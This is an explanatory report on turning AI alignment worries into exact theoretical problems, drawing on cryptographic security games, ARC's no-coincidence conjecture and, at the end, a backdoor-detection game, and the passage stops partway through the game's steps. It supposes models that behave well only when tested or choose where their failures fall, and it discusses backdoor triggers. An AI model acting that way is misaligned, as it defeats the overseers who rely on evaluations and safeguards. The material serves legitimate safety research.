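# What Makes an AI Alignment Problem Well Posed for Theorists

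## What theorists expect of a problem and what alignment needs from one

AI alignment is the part of AI research that tries to get AI systems to pursue the aims people intend for them, even when nobody is checking. The central worry is that systems more capable than today's might act on their own toward ends nobody chose, and that people could no longer stop them. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for staff of the AI company Anthropic, evhub (2025) rates most current language models as pretty well aligned but remains very worried about later ones. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, said in its alignment team's May 2025 agenda that it knew of no technical safeguard that would stay reliable past artificial general intelligence, the point at which AI matches people across the board.

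Most alignment research is experimental. Researchers train a model, try a safeguard and see whether it works. That gives weak evidence about systems that don't exist yet, and even weaker evidence about a system that behaves well in tests because it can distinguish them from deployment. A theorem would be better, since it covers every system that meets its conditions, including systems nobody has built. But theoretical computer scientists and mathematicians work on problems with exact statements, and alignment researchers have been slow to produce them.

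### A theorist advertises for problems

Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas at Austin spent most of his career on the theory of quantum computers. In 2022 he took leave to work on safety at OpenAI. In *OpenAI!*, his announcement of the move, he asked what, if anything, computational complexity theory could contribute to getting an AI to do what people want, and admitted that he did not know.

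Aaronson had followed the alignment community since about 2006 but kept his distance, for reasons that would apply to any field. He told students in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* that November that a problem has to be tractable as well as big, and that progress needs either experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory. Alignment seemed to him to have had neither. He feared that without them, the influential people in a field decide which questions are important. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, he explained that experiments and theory both give researchers an external check that can show when they are wrong. Quantum computing managed for decades with hardly any experiments because its mathematics was so definite, while deep learning had so much data that it could manage with hardly any theory. He thought a field with neither should work on small parts of its problem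 for which it has at least one.

By then researchers had begun to run the experiments on language models, but the theory came more slowly. In October 2025 Aaronson spoke at an alignment workshop run by AISI. The written version, *Theory and AI Alignment*, describes the field's recent progress as almost entirely empirical. After three or four years of part-time work, he still had no systematic answer to what theorists can do. He had a collection of "vignettes", the best known of which was a scheme for watermarking text from language models. He asked anyone with a theory problem motivated by alignment to email it to him, and offered his group as a kind of consulting shop.

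Lack of interest does not explain this. Aaronson had a three-year grant and was hiring. In autumn 2026 he announced a course on alignment theory at Austin (recorded in the blog post before his *The Mathocalypse*, 2026), and Aaron Roth was teaching a graduate course at the University of Pennsylvania, *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, with topics from voting theory to debate between AIs. People and money were available, but problem statements that a theorist could work on were scarcer, at least by Aaronson's account.

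### Two senses of "well posed"

Mathematicians have a technical meaning for "well posed", which goes back to Jacques Hadamard in the early twentieth century. It applies to problems in which one computes a solution from given data, such as tomorrow's temperatures from today's. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, under *Well-posed problem*, lists three conditions: a solution exists for any data, it is unique, and it is stable. Stability means that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that data closer together than δ have solutions closer together than ε. Differentiation fails this last condition. Adding ε·sin(t/ε²) to a function changes the function by at most ε but changes its derivative by as much as 1/ε. If ε is 0.01, an error of at most 0.01 in the function can produce an error of up to 100 in its derivative.

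People who ask for well-posed alignment problems mean something looser than Hadamard did. In their sense, a problem is well posed if it is stated so exactly that two competent strangers would agree whether a proposed answer settles it. The problem need not have a unique solution, or any solution, since a proof that none exists also settles it. Differentiating noisy data is ill posed by Hadamard's definition but well posed in this looser sense. Hadamard's conditions only make sense for a problem that is already stated exactly, because they depend on what the data are and how distance between them is measured. Most alignment questions do not yet have an exact statement. The rest of this report uses the looser sense.

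### A small vocabulary

Complexity theorists define a problem as a family of instances. "Find a factor of this number" is a problem, 91 is an instance, and the instance size is the number of digits. A worst-case guarantee holds for every instance. An average-case guarantee holds for instances drawn from a stated distribution, and the choice of distribution can make a hard problem trivial. For example, a program that always prints "2" finds a factor of half of all whole numbers but fails on every product of two large primes.

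The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the instance size, such as n² or n³. Deciding whether a number is even is in P. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, take a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers (its weights) that training has adjusted, and suppose it reads n bits and outputs one. Deciding whether some input makes it output 1 is in NP, because such an input is itself a proof that can be checked by running the network. The problem is also NP-hard, as Aaronson notes, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for everything in NP. Trying every input is infeasible, since a network that reads 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ of them.

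The opposite question, whether a network never outputs 1, is in coNP, the class of problems where every "no" has a short proof. One input that makes the network output 1 proves the answer is "no", but if the answer is "yes", there may be no short proof. This question is relevant to safety because an output of 1 can stand for a catastrophic action.

Whether P equals NP was still open in late November 2026, but Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had on the same day released proofs of an algebraic analogue that theorists had regarded as a warm-up since the late 1970s. The analogue concerns the permanent, a quantity computed from an n × n table of numbers. Anthropic's proof shows that any circuit of additions and multiplications that computes the permanent needs at least exp(c·(log n)^(4/3)) gates, for some constant c > 0.

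That is an asymptotic statement, a claim about what happens as n grows without limit. The bound eventually outgrows every power of n, as the conjecture required, but this may happen only when n is very large. If c were 1 and the logarithm natural, the bound would overtake n³ only at n = e²⁷, a table with some 500 billion rows. Alignment researchers hope for asymptotic guarantees too. UK AISI uses the term for proofs that a training process meets some specification if it gets enough resources, such as good human data, training time and network capacity. Such a proof does not by itself establish how much a particular system needs.

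Such guarantees usually leave a small failure rate ε. A small ε is reassuring if the failures fall at random, but UK AISI points out that a sufficiently advanced model might choose where they fall. The solution then has to withstand the model as an adversary, which is a party with stated powers, knowledge and a goal. For example, suppose a bank adds a last digit to each account number so that all the digits sum to a multiple of ten. This check catches any error in a single digit, because the sum is no longer a multiple of ten, but a forger can pass it by raising one digit and lowering another by the same amount.

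A reduction, finally, is a proof that solving one problem would solve another. Since xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, anyone with a fast way to square numbers has a fast way to multiply them. It follows that if multiplication is slow, squaring must be slow too. Most security proofs in cryptography use reductions in this second way, showing that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve some problem that everybody believes is hard.

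### The security game

The word "secure" was once as vague in cryptography as "aligned" is now, but cryptographers have since defined it. According to Naor's *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003), most of this progress came in the previous twenty years. Naor says a definition of security specifies what access the adversary has to the system and what counts as a failure.

His example is the digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a message and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The definition is a game in which an adversary repeatedly picks a message and receives a valid signature on it, for as many rounds as its time allows. It can base each choice on what it has already seen. To win, it must then produce a valid signature on a message it never submitted. For an instance size n, a time limit t and a probability ε, the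 scheme is secure if no adversary that runs within time t wins with probability greater than ε, taken over the random choice of key and the adversary's own coin flips.

Applying this definition requires no judgement. It covers every strategy, including those no one has thought of. It also favours the attacker, who picks the sample messages and wins even if the forged message is gibberish. A scheme that meets the definition is therefore also secure against a thief who only intercepts a few signed letters.

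### Assumptions that someone could catch out

With few exceptions, cryptographers cannot prove outright that a scheme is secure in the game, because they would have to show that some computation is hard, which complexity theory cannot yet do. They instead assume that a computation is hard (assumption A) and prove that either the scheme is secure or A is false. The value of such a proof depends on A.

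Naor opens with an example of the problem. Alice tells Bob that she has a new signature scheme with very short signatures, and Bob asks what its security is based on. She says it is based on a new function and the assumption that someone who has seen many signed messages still cannot produce a new one. This assumption is hardly weaker than the claim that her scheme is secure.

He proposes a public challenge as the remedy. If an assumption is false, someone who knows how to break it should be able to prove that by solving a published puzzle, and the publisher should be able to check the solution with little computation. He grades assumptions by how much computation this process takes.

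| Grade | Cost of setting the puzzle and checking a solution | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiently falsifiable | Polynomial in n and log(1/ε) | Factoring is hard |
| Falsifiable | May grow with 1/ε | Inverting RSA encryption is hard |
| Somewhat falsifiable | Checker may have to run the attacker's program | A given signature scheme is unforgeable |
| None of these | No clear way to tell whether the attacker has won | "Knowledge of exponent" |

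When ε is small, 1/ε is much larger than log(1/ε). For example, if ε is one in a trillion, 1/ε is a trillion and log(1/ε) is about 40 in base two.

Even the hardness of factoring takes some care to test. The assumption is that no algorithm running in time t can factor a random product of two n-bit primes with probability better than ε. Publishing one such product as a challenge is not a reliable test of this. If a fraction 2ε of the products are easy to factor and the rest are hard, the assumption is false, but someone who can factor the easy ones will almost never win, because the published number is almost never one of them. Naor's fix is to publish a random hash function h (a function that scrambles long numbers into shorter ones) and a target value c, and to accept any two n-bit primes p and q with h(pq) = c. Many products meet that condition, almost certainly including some easy ones,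 and the attacker can try them all. The challenge is still short, and checking an answer takes one multiplication, one evaluation of h and two primality tests.

Signature schemes do worse because the adversary chooses its questions as it goes, so there is no fixed puzzle to publish. The assumption at the bottom of the table fails for a different reason. Take a number g and a second number h = gˣ, where x is secret, in arithmetic modulo a prime. The assumption says that anyone who outputs a pair of the form (gᶻ, hᶻ) must "know" z, meaning that for every program that outputs such pairs there exists another that outputs the same pairs along with z. Producing a program that seems not to "know" z does not refute this, since the companion program may exist without anyone having found it. Naor attributes the problem to the order of the quantifiers, "for every" followed by "there exists". In alignment,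 the claim "for every trained network there exists an explanation of what it does" has the same form, and a network that nobody has managed to explain does not refute it.

The test has limits, several of which Naor lists himself. Passing it makes an assumption checkable but not necessarily important. The test ignores how long people have tried to break an assumption. An attacker with more computing power than the designer allowed for can also solve the puzzle by brute force without refuting the assumption. And one of the field's great theorems, that any one-way function (easy to compute, hard to invert) yields a generator of pseudorandom numbers, barely counts as progress under the test, because the assumption and the conclusion both receive the "falsifiable" grade.

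Twelve years later, Goldwasser and Kalai (2015) returned to Naor's classification in *Cryptographic Assumptions* because they thought the situation had become worse. A security proof is only as good as its assumption, and cryptographers were producing new assumptions that were complex to define, difficult to interpret and sometimes hard to separate from the schemes that used them. Goldwasser and Kalai wanted assumptions to have substantial implications for complexity theory, and their main principle is that a hardness assumption should be independent of the construction it supports. Alice's assumption fails this test, as would the assumption that a training method leaves no dishonest strategy in place, if it were used to prove that the method yields an honest model.

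Complexity theorists hold themselves to a similar rule. *On Cryptographic Assumptions*, a note prompted by a 2013 panel discussion, calls it unthinkable for a complexity theory paper to claim a conditional result without stating the condition. One of its examples is the Unique Games Conjecture, on which many results about approximate optimization depended. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture. Aaronson wrote on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, that the proof came with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and that apparently no human had yet understood it. The conjecture was stated exactly enough for a program to check the proof in place of the two competent strangers.

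### Exactness and faithfulness

The signature game has five parts that any problem statement for theorists needs. The first four are the objects (keys, messages and signatures), an adversary with stated access and a time limit, an instance size n, and a success criterion, which is producing a valid signature on a fresh message. The fifth is the link to the concern, the reason to believe that someone who cannot win the game also cannot empty a bank account. This link is usually outside the mathematics.

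Faithfulness, the degree to which solving the formal problem would reduce the original worry, is imperfect even in cryptography. Naor observes that real devices leak information through their power consumption and timing, neither of which appears in the usual definitions, and that people often call the human user the weakest link. Cryptographers can accept this partly because the formal object and the real one are so close. A signature in the game is the same string of bits as a signature on a contract.

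The goal of alignment is hard to state mathematically. Aaronson recalls that when OpenAI recruited him, its alignment team was most excited about debate, in which a weak but trustworthy judge gets the truth from powerful systems that it does not trust. Complexity theory has well-known theorems that seem suited to this. One of them, IP = PSPACE, shows that a verifier with little time can question an all-powerful prover and reliably check the answer to any problem that a computer with a modest amount of memory could solve. But the theorem needs a mathematical statement to check. Aaronson asks how anyone would write "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" as such a statement, and whether doing so isn't something like 90 per cent of the problem.

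A theorist can make the objects simple enough to reason about exactly, but they may then no longer resemble the systems that people fear. *About This Course*, the outline of a 2024 alignment course, openly accepts this tradeoff. It says that idealized models of powerful AI, such as perfect planners, often permit precise statements but will certainly differ from future systems in crucial ways. It defends using them because one can examine the assumptions and see whether the conclusions are likely to change. In the slides for *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, Conitzer asks whether researchers go back and forth between theories of abstract superintelligence and today's language models "a bit too easily". If a theorist instead states the problem in terms close to the original worry, nobody can tell when it is solved.

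UK AISI hopes to get round this by dividing the work. Its alignment team writes out the argument needed to show that a system would be safe under a given plan, looks for gaps, and expects that many of them can become well-defined subproblems in existing fields such as theoretical computer science. The theorist would get an exact question, and the surrounding argument would connect that question to the concern. The team judged that there were already enough problems for the number of theorists in alignment to grow tenfold.

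The agenda's list of problems helps explain why Aaronson was still appealing for problems at AISI's own workshop five months later. The agenda sets out seven theoretical problems arising from debate, and three of them are requests for definitions: of honesty, of a search process that a model cannot exploit, and of the intuition that deliberate mistakes are worse than accidental ones. The team conceded that many of its problems were not yet concrete enough to work on. The gap between what is exact and what is wanted is especially clear for honesty, because debate currently targets correct answers, and a system can be honest but wrong.

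A reader replying to the agenda doubted that every item could be stated as a definition. A fuzzy notion may be manageable while it stays small, but "systematic human error" could become as large as the alignment problem itself if one models people in enough detail. A response from AISI's side proposed starting with a computation that consults people and assuming they are wrong on some unknown fraction ε of the questions. The task is then to find a debate protocol that detects when errors on a badly chosen fraction ε could change the final answer, and that reports uncertainty when they could. Theorists can work on this problem, but it still requires a big assumption about people, as the response conceded, though a weaker one than assuming that their errors are unbiased.

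## Turning an informal belief into a formal statement

Mathematicians often hold firm beliefs about statements that nobody has proved. Most believe, for example, that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Gowers (2023) argues that these judgements are less about whether a statement is true than about whether there is likely to be a reason for it. He connects the two with a "no-miracle" principle that surprising mathematical statements are true only when something explains them. Nobody can see a reason for π to favour one digit, so it probably doesn't. Gowers applies the principle only to sufficiently natural statements, and he sets out criteria for naturalness.

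The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies how to explain neural networks, tried to turn this principle into an exact conjecture, which it formulated in 2023 and published in 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. ARC's informal version is that any "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics happens for a reason. If 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s, someone should be able to explain why. The explanation need not be a proof. For example, primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave remainder 1. Mathematicians have a good heuristic explanation for this, but the proof that ARC mentions has to assume strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

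ARC cares because a trained neural network is a coincidence of this kind. It predicts its training data far better than a network with random weights would, and ARC wants to explain why from the weights. Humans need not understand the explanation, since ARC wants to feed it to other algorithms, which would estimate the risk of rare disasters or flag outputs that the network produced for unusual reasons. This plan assumes that such explanations exist. ARC believes they do because it believes that all surprising mathematical structure has an explanation. Some of the researchers it spoke to did not share this intuition, and it is hard to argue about a claim that vague. ARC wrote that if the formal version of this claim turned out to be false, it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable and change direction.

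### The drafts that failed

In each draft, ARC chooses a type of object, such as a graph or a circuit, and a property P that random objects almost never have. ARC then conjectures that a fast algorithm V, the verifier, can recognise explanations of P. V is given an object and an advice string π, so it only has to check π, not find it. For every object with property P, some short π makes V accept, while for nearly all random objects no π does.

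ARC began with triangles in random graphs. Each graph has three groups of n points, and any two points from different groups are joined with probability 1/√n. Such a graph typically has about 3n^1.5 edges and n^1.5 triangles. With n = 10,000, that is three million edges and a million triangles, give or take a few thousand. ARC called a graph an outrageous coincidence if it had at least n^(1.75+ε) triangles for some fixed ε > 0, which at this size means more than ten million. A verifier with plenty of time could count the triangles, so ARC gave V only enough time to read through the list of edges.

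With that limit, the no-coincidence principle for triangles is true. In one proof, V first checks that no point has an unusual number of neighbours. In a graph that passes, so many triangles force a large-scale pattern between two of the groups. One can give every point a positive or negative weight so that edges join points of the same sign much more often than they could in a random graph. The advice string lists the weights, and V adds up their products over the edges. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to larger polygons and to permanents. But a single kind of pattern accounts for every graph with too many triangles, and ARC concluded that these settings were not rich enough to be interesting.

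Circuits of logic gates are much richer, since mathematicians can restate many problems, including Goldbach's conjecture, as questions about what a circuit outputs. In ARC's first draft of a formal statement about circuits, a circuit C reads n bits and outputs a single bit, and the coincidence is that C outputs 1 on every input. This draft has two faults.

The first is that V can succeed by sampling. It runs C on seven inputs chosen at random and accepts if the output is 1 each time. Every circuit with the property passes. A circuit that behaves like a random function passes with probability 1/128, so V rejects more than 99 per cent of such circuits. V uses neither the circuit's internal structure nor π. The draft would therefore be true, but we would learn nothing about explanations from it.

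The second fault is that random circuits do not behave like random functions. A circuit with many layers of random gates usually gives the same output whatever the input. Suppose that two inputs lead to different values on half the wires in some layer. If a gate in the next layer reads two of that layer's wires, at least one of them differs with probability 3/4, and a random gate then gives different outputs half the time. So only 3/8 of the wires differ in the next layer, about 0.30 in the one after that, and the fraction keeps falling. Once no wires differ, all later layers are identical for the two inputs. About half of all such circuits therefore output 1 on every input, so it is not a surprising coincidence when one does. V would have to accept all of them and also reject 99 per cent of random circuits, which is impossible, so the draft is false for these circuits, again for a reason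 unrelated to explanations.

ARC's next draft fixed the sampling problem. C now reads 2n bits and outputs n bits, and the coincidence is that it never outputs n zeros. There are 2^(2n) inputs and 2^n possible outputs, so a random function would output n zeros on about 2^n inputs, which is only a 2^−n fraction of them. With n = 100, a verifier would have to try about 10³⁰ inputs to find one that gives n zeros, so it can no longer use sampling to check whether a circuit has the property. The second fault remained, because a deep random circuit still collapses to a constant, and that constant is almost never n zeros, so the circuit almost always has the property.

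Reversible circuits solved this problem. In a reversible circuit, every gate is a bijection, so different inputs to the gate always give different outputs. The Toffoli gate, for example, flips its third bit if the first two are both 1. Two inputs to the circuit can therefore never merge. Theorists conjecture that deep random reversible circuits are hard to distinguish from random permutations of all possible strings.

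### The conjecture

Let C be a reversible circuit that reads 3n bits and outputs 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. ARC conjectures that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which reads C and an advice string π, such that:

- for every C for which P(C) is true, there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C with V(C, π) = 1;
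- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits C, there is no such π.

ARC suggests defining a random circuit as one with n² layers of n gates, where each gate acts on three randomly assigned wires and is equally likely to be any of the 8! = 40,320 bijections on three bits. ARC thinks the exact distribution probably matters little if the circuit is deep enough to mix its inputs well.

How unlikely is P(C)? Treat C as a random permutation. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, since the other 2n bits are free. For each of them, the output ends in n zeros with probability about 2^−n, almost independently of the rest. The chance that none of them does is therefore

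(1 − 2^−n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n),

because (1 − 2^−n)^(2^n) is close to 1/e and the exponent contains 2^n copies of that. For n = 10 this is e^(−1024), or about 10^−445.

The true fraction is higher, as ARC points out, because some circuits have P for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that negates every bit turns n final zeros into n ones, so P holds. ARC believes that every circuit with P has some structure that makes P hold, though usually a less obvious one, and that a short string can describe that structure.

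*Pseudorandom Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits* (2024) proves that when a random reversible circuit has about n·k² layers, ignoring logarithmic factors, its outputs on any k inputs are distributed almost as a random permutation's would be. Nobody has proved that random reversible circuits behave like random permutations in every respect, but the case k = 2 already gives a useful bound on the chance that P(C) holds. On average, 2^n inputs violate P. If pairs of outputs are close enough to independent, the variance of the number of violations is also about 2^n. Chebyshev's inequality then bounds the chance of no violations by the variance divided by the squared mean, which is about 2^−n. For n = 10 this is about one in 1,024, a much weaker bound than 10^−445 but still well below the 1 per cent of random circuits that V may accept.

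ARC means "outrageous" in a stronger sense, in which P is so unlikely that no circuit should have it by luck. This holds only for large enough n. At n = 10 a circuit has 1,000 gates, and the choice of gates alone allows about 10^4605 circuits. Each has P with probability 10^−445, so a great many would have it by luck. At n = 20 the probability is about 10^−455,000 and there are fewer than 10^70,000 circuits, so we would expect none to have P by luck. The conjecture is asymptotic, and n = 10 is too small to test the intuition behind it.

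### Why 99 per cent and not 100

Suppose V had to reject every circuit for which P(C) is false. An accepted π would then be a short proof of P(C), so deciding whether P(C) is true would be in NP. But this problem is also coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in coNP, so NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, such a V exists. The 100 per cent version is therefore equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC and most complexity theorists think is false.

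The hardness proof is a reduction from circuit satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some input makes a circuit output 1. Let D be an ordinary circuit that reads n bits and outputs one bit. The reduction uses D to define a circuit C′ that acts on three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. C′ never changes x or y. It flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0 and leaves z unchanged if D(x) = 1. Applying C′ twice restores the original input, so C′ is reversible.

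Now let z be all zeros. If some x makes D output 1, then C′ returns (x, y, z) unchanged, the output ends in n zeros, and P(C′) is false. If no such x exists, C′ always turns the zeros into ones, and P(C′) is true. So P(C′) is true exactly when D is unsatisfiable. ARC mistakenly wrote "satisfiable" in its footnote. Satisfiability is the standard hard problem for NP and unsatisfiability is the one for coNP, so the reduction supports ARC's claim only with this correction.

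V is much easier to build if it may be wrong on 1 per cent of random circuits, because it can then accept any circuit that looks suspicious. ARC gives the example of a circuit that leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Only 2^n settings of the scrambled part matter, so the chance that none of them violates P is about 1/e, or 37 per cent. Some of these circuits will therefore have P by chance. V has to accept those, and can do so by accepting every circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged. It will be wrong about most of them, but they are such a tiny fraction of random circuits that the 1 per cent allowance covers the errors.

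De Bona's *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that the 99 per cent can be raised to 99.9999, given an extra assumption. Call a circuit a false positive if P is false for it but V accepts it with some π. That π and an input that violates P together form a short proof that the circuit is a false positive, so recognising false positives is in NP. Deciding whether a circuit violates P is NP-complete, so there is a polynomial-time function f such that C is a false positive exactly when f(C) violates P.

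If C has P, it is not a false positive, so f(C) also has P and some advice string makes V accept f(C). De Bona's new verifier takes two advice strings, one for C and one for f(C), and accepts only if V accepts both. It still accepts every circuit with P, and it rejects any false positive C for which V rejects f(C) for every advice string. The extra assumption, Reduction-Regularity, is that one can always choose f so that this removes at least a fixed fraction δ of the false positives. After m rounds, at most a fraction 0.01·(1 − δ)^m of the random circuits that violate P remain as false positives.

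Lowering the error rate this way makes the verifier slower. If δ = 0.1, it takes 88 rounds to reduce the error rate from 1 per cent to one in a million. Each round may raise the bound on V's running time to some power. Even if that power is only 1.1, the exponent in the bound grows more than 4,000-fold over those rounds. V still runs in polynomial time for any fixed error rate, but one can't let the error rate go to zero and conclude that NP = coNP.

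De Bona was inclined to think that the conjecture is false, and that the stronger version should make people somewhat more doubtful of the original. ARC researchers who replied under De Bona's post found the amplified version plausible and said that an unconditional proof of it would not much lower their confidence. They did not see why Reduction-Regularity should hold. They also noted that if the required resources grew much more slowly, in proportion to log(1/ε) for an error rate ε, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. There are only exponentially many circuits of a given size, so one could set ε below one over their number, and V would then never be wrong.

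### Checking a draft for trivial answers

Anyone who writes a statement of this form can check it for the same faults before publishing it. To see whether it is trivially true, one can try the simplest possible verifiers, such as one that ignores π and samples inputs instead, or one that rejects every circuit. The second would work if the circuits contained only Toffoli gates. Such a circuit always sends the all-zeros input to the all-zeros output, so P(C) is never true and V never has to accept. ARC's distribution avoids this problem because it draws from all 40,320 gates, most of which change three zeros into something else.

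One can check whether a draft is trivially false by estimating how often a random object has the property. If more than 1 per cent of random objects have it, no verifier can accept every object with the property and still reject 99 per cent of random ones.

A draft can also turn out to be a famous open problem stated in different terms, in which case theorists would have little reason to expect progress on it. A good way to check is to move each constant to its extreme, as with the change from 99 to 100 per cent. ARC's conjecture only partly passes this check. It would follow from NP = coNP, so disproving it would also prove that NP ≠ coNP and therefore that P ≠ NP, as De Bona's post points out. A sceptic can more realistically aim for a conditional disproof, which assumes that some other problem is hard.

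Proving the conjecture may be no easier. ARC suspects that if it is true, it is independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has P by luck. ARC would accept a specific verifier that very probably works, even if no one can ever prove that it does. Success would then again depend partly on judgement, because people who would agree about a proof might disagree about whether a verifier "very probably works".

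### From circuits to neural networks

Paul Christiano, who raised the question at ARC, asked it about reversible circuits, which are quite unlike neural networks. According to Aaronson, who has worked on the question with his student John Dunbar, Christiano would have asked it about neural networks directly if random networks were not so hard to handle. Many random networks compute a nearly constant function, which is the same problem that spoiled ARC's first drafts about circuits.

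Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out which networks avoid this. Each neuron takes a weighted sum z of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed activation function σ to it. The weights are random numbers from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). Dunbar and Aaronson feed two different inputs to the same network and follow the correlation k between the resulting sums. In a very wide network, the correlation in the next layer is

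k′ = E[σ(z₁)σ(z₂)] / E[σ(z)²],

where z₁ and z₂ are Gaussian numbers with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation k, and E denotes an average. If k = 0, then z₁ and z₂ are independent and k′ = E[σ(z)]² / E[σ(z)²]. So uncorrelated inputs stay uncorrelated only if σ has a Gaussian mean of zero. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that this condition is also sufficient if σ is nonlinear. The correlation then shrinks exponentially with depth for any two inputs that are not multiples of each other.

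ReLU, the most familiar activation function, fails the test. It returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Its Gaussian mean is 1/√(2π), about 0.40, and the mean of its square is 1/2. Two uncorrelated inputs therefore have correlation 1/π, or 0.32, after one layer. The correlation rises to 0.49 after the second layer and 0.60 after the third, and eventually approaches 1. Subtracting 1/√(2π) from ReLU solves the problem. A correlation of 0.5 then falls to 0.43, then to 0.36, and continues towards zero. (Aaronson's blog mistakenly gives the shift as 1/√π.) The S-shaped function tanh needs no shift, because its positive and negative halves cancel.

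The theorem depends on an approximation for wide networks, and the width generally has to grow exponentially with the depth. Even then, Dunbar and Aaronson show only that the dependence between outputs is polynomially small. For reversible circuits, they take a stronger result from *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* (Gay, He and colleagues, 2025), which shows that the dependence is exponentially small. However, the networks are closer to what alignment researchers care about.

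Dunbar and Aaronson end with a version of the conjecture for tanh networks. The network reads n numbers, each 1 or −1, and outputs n numbers. The coincidence is that the output is never all negative. As printed, this version is trivially false if the outputs behave as if they were independent. There are 2^n inputs, and each gives an all-negative output with probability 2^−n, so the coincidence holds for about 1/e, or 37 per cent, of random networks. V cannot accept all of these and still reject 99 per cent of random networks, as the conjecture requires.

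The version on Aaronson's blog has 2n input bits and n outputs, which brings the chance that a random network never gives an all-negative output back down to e^(−2^n). He suggests thinking of that output as the one where the AI kills everybody. The question is whether a network that never produces it must have some short evidence of that in its weights.

### Reasons for doubt

Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their version is true, but Aaronson is sceptical on his blog. He thinks that when a network has the property, it may by default have it for some "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". Cryptography gives some basis for this worry. In that field, obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it does the same thing but nobody can tell how. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues have explored obfuscating reversible circuits by making many small random changes, none of which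 affects what the circuit computes.

Obfuscation of that sort would not refute the conjecture, though. Suppose someone starts with the circuit that negates every bit and scrambles it beyond recognition in a polynomial number of small steps. The list of steps is a valid π, since V can undo them one at a time and arrive at the simple circuit. The conjecture requires only that π exists, so a counterexample would need circuits that have P and no short history of this kind. But ARC needs explanations that someone can find, and a list known only to the obfuscator doesn't help anyone inspecting the circuit. So the conjecture could be true without giving ARC everything it wants.

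Readers of ARC's post raised a more general objection, that some facts are true for no reason shorter than checking them. Logicians know of true statements whose shortest proofs are extremely long, and the behaviour of many simple programs seems impossible to predict except by running them. ARC replies first that an explanation can be a heuristic argument rather than a proof. It also argues that some coincidences should be expected. If each of the 1,024 possibilities that 10 bits can specify has a 1 per cent chance of being true, about ten will be true, and nobody should look for a reason. ARC claims only that there is a reason when coincidences are much more common than such a count predicts. This replaces Gowers's requirement that a statement be natural with something one can calculate. It does not prove the principle, and the reader who pressed this objection was not persuaded.

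The evidence for the conjecture is thin. ARC experimented with small reversible circuits that satisfy P and could immediately see why each one did, but it acknowledges that large circuits may be different. ARC also reports that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. One sceptic, awestover, expected in *refuting NCP* that the principle would hold for "dumb reasons" in compressible systems and fail in general.

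ARC has conceded that the conjecture might be settled in a way that misses the point. There could be a verifier that works even though its advice strings describe no recognisable structure, or a sampling trick nobody has thought of. The conjecture could also be false because ARC stated it incorrectly. ARC considers an unsatisfying proof more likely than an unsatisfying disproof, and said it would revise the conjecture if someone trivialized it.

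No one had published a proof or a disproof by early December 2026, and ARC had largely moved on. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes an agenda built around a different idea, the matching sampling principle, which concerns estimates of a network's average output. On 4 December, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a strengthened form of that principle. After studying the counterexample, they were confident that it was a fundamental obstacle rather than a loophole in the wording. They could have reworded the conjecture to close a loophole and tried again, but this counterexample mostly ended the line of research.

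## Choosing the adversary

ARC's verifier has to work for every circuit with the property P. This is equivalent to letting an opponent who knows how the verifier works pick the circuit. An adversary in a problem statement is a way of writing "for every", and the adversary's powers determine which cases "every" covers.

The rules of the signature game fixed what the forger could ask for and what counted as a win. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) lists similar choices for attacks on machine learning systems. The attacker may want any error or a specific one. It may know the model's weights or see only the model's answers to queries. It may have to start from a given input or be free to make one from scratch. Cryptographers would add a limit on computing time.

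The order of moves matters as much as any of these. If spammers settle on a method before the people who run the filter respond, the method produces some distribution of messages that the defenders can sample and train on. If the filter comes first and the spammers adapt to it, there is no fixed distribution to learn. Gilmer and colleagues think that confusion about the order of moves wasted a good deal of work. Researchers proposed ways to detect manipulated images, and others then defeated them with attacks designed to evade the detectors. Clearer rules might have prevented that cycle.

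### The backdoor game

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on inputs containing a secret trigger. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) concludes that no defence can find every backdoor in an arbitrary network, and that researchers need a more restricted question. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, a paper from ARC, supply one. Their defender does not have to judge a whole model, only whether the input in front of it is the trigger. The players agree on a class F of functions that read n bits and output 0 or 1. The game then has four steps:

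1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D over inputs and a function f from F.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from D.
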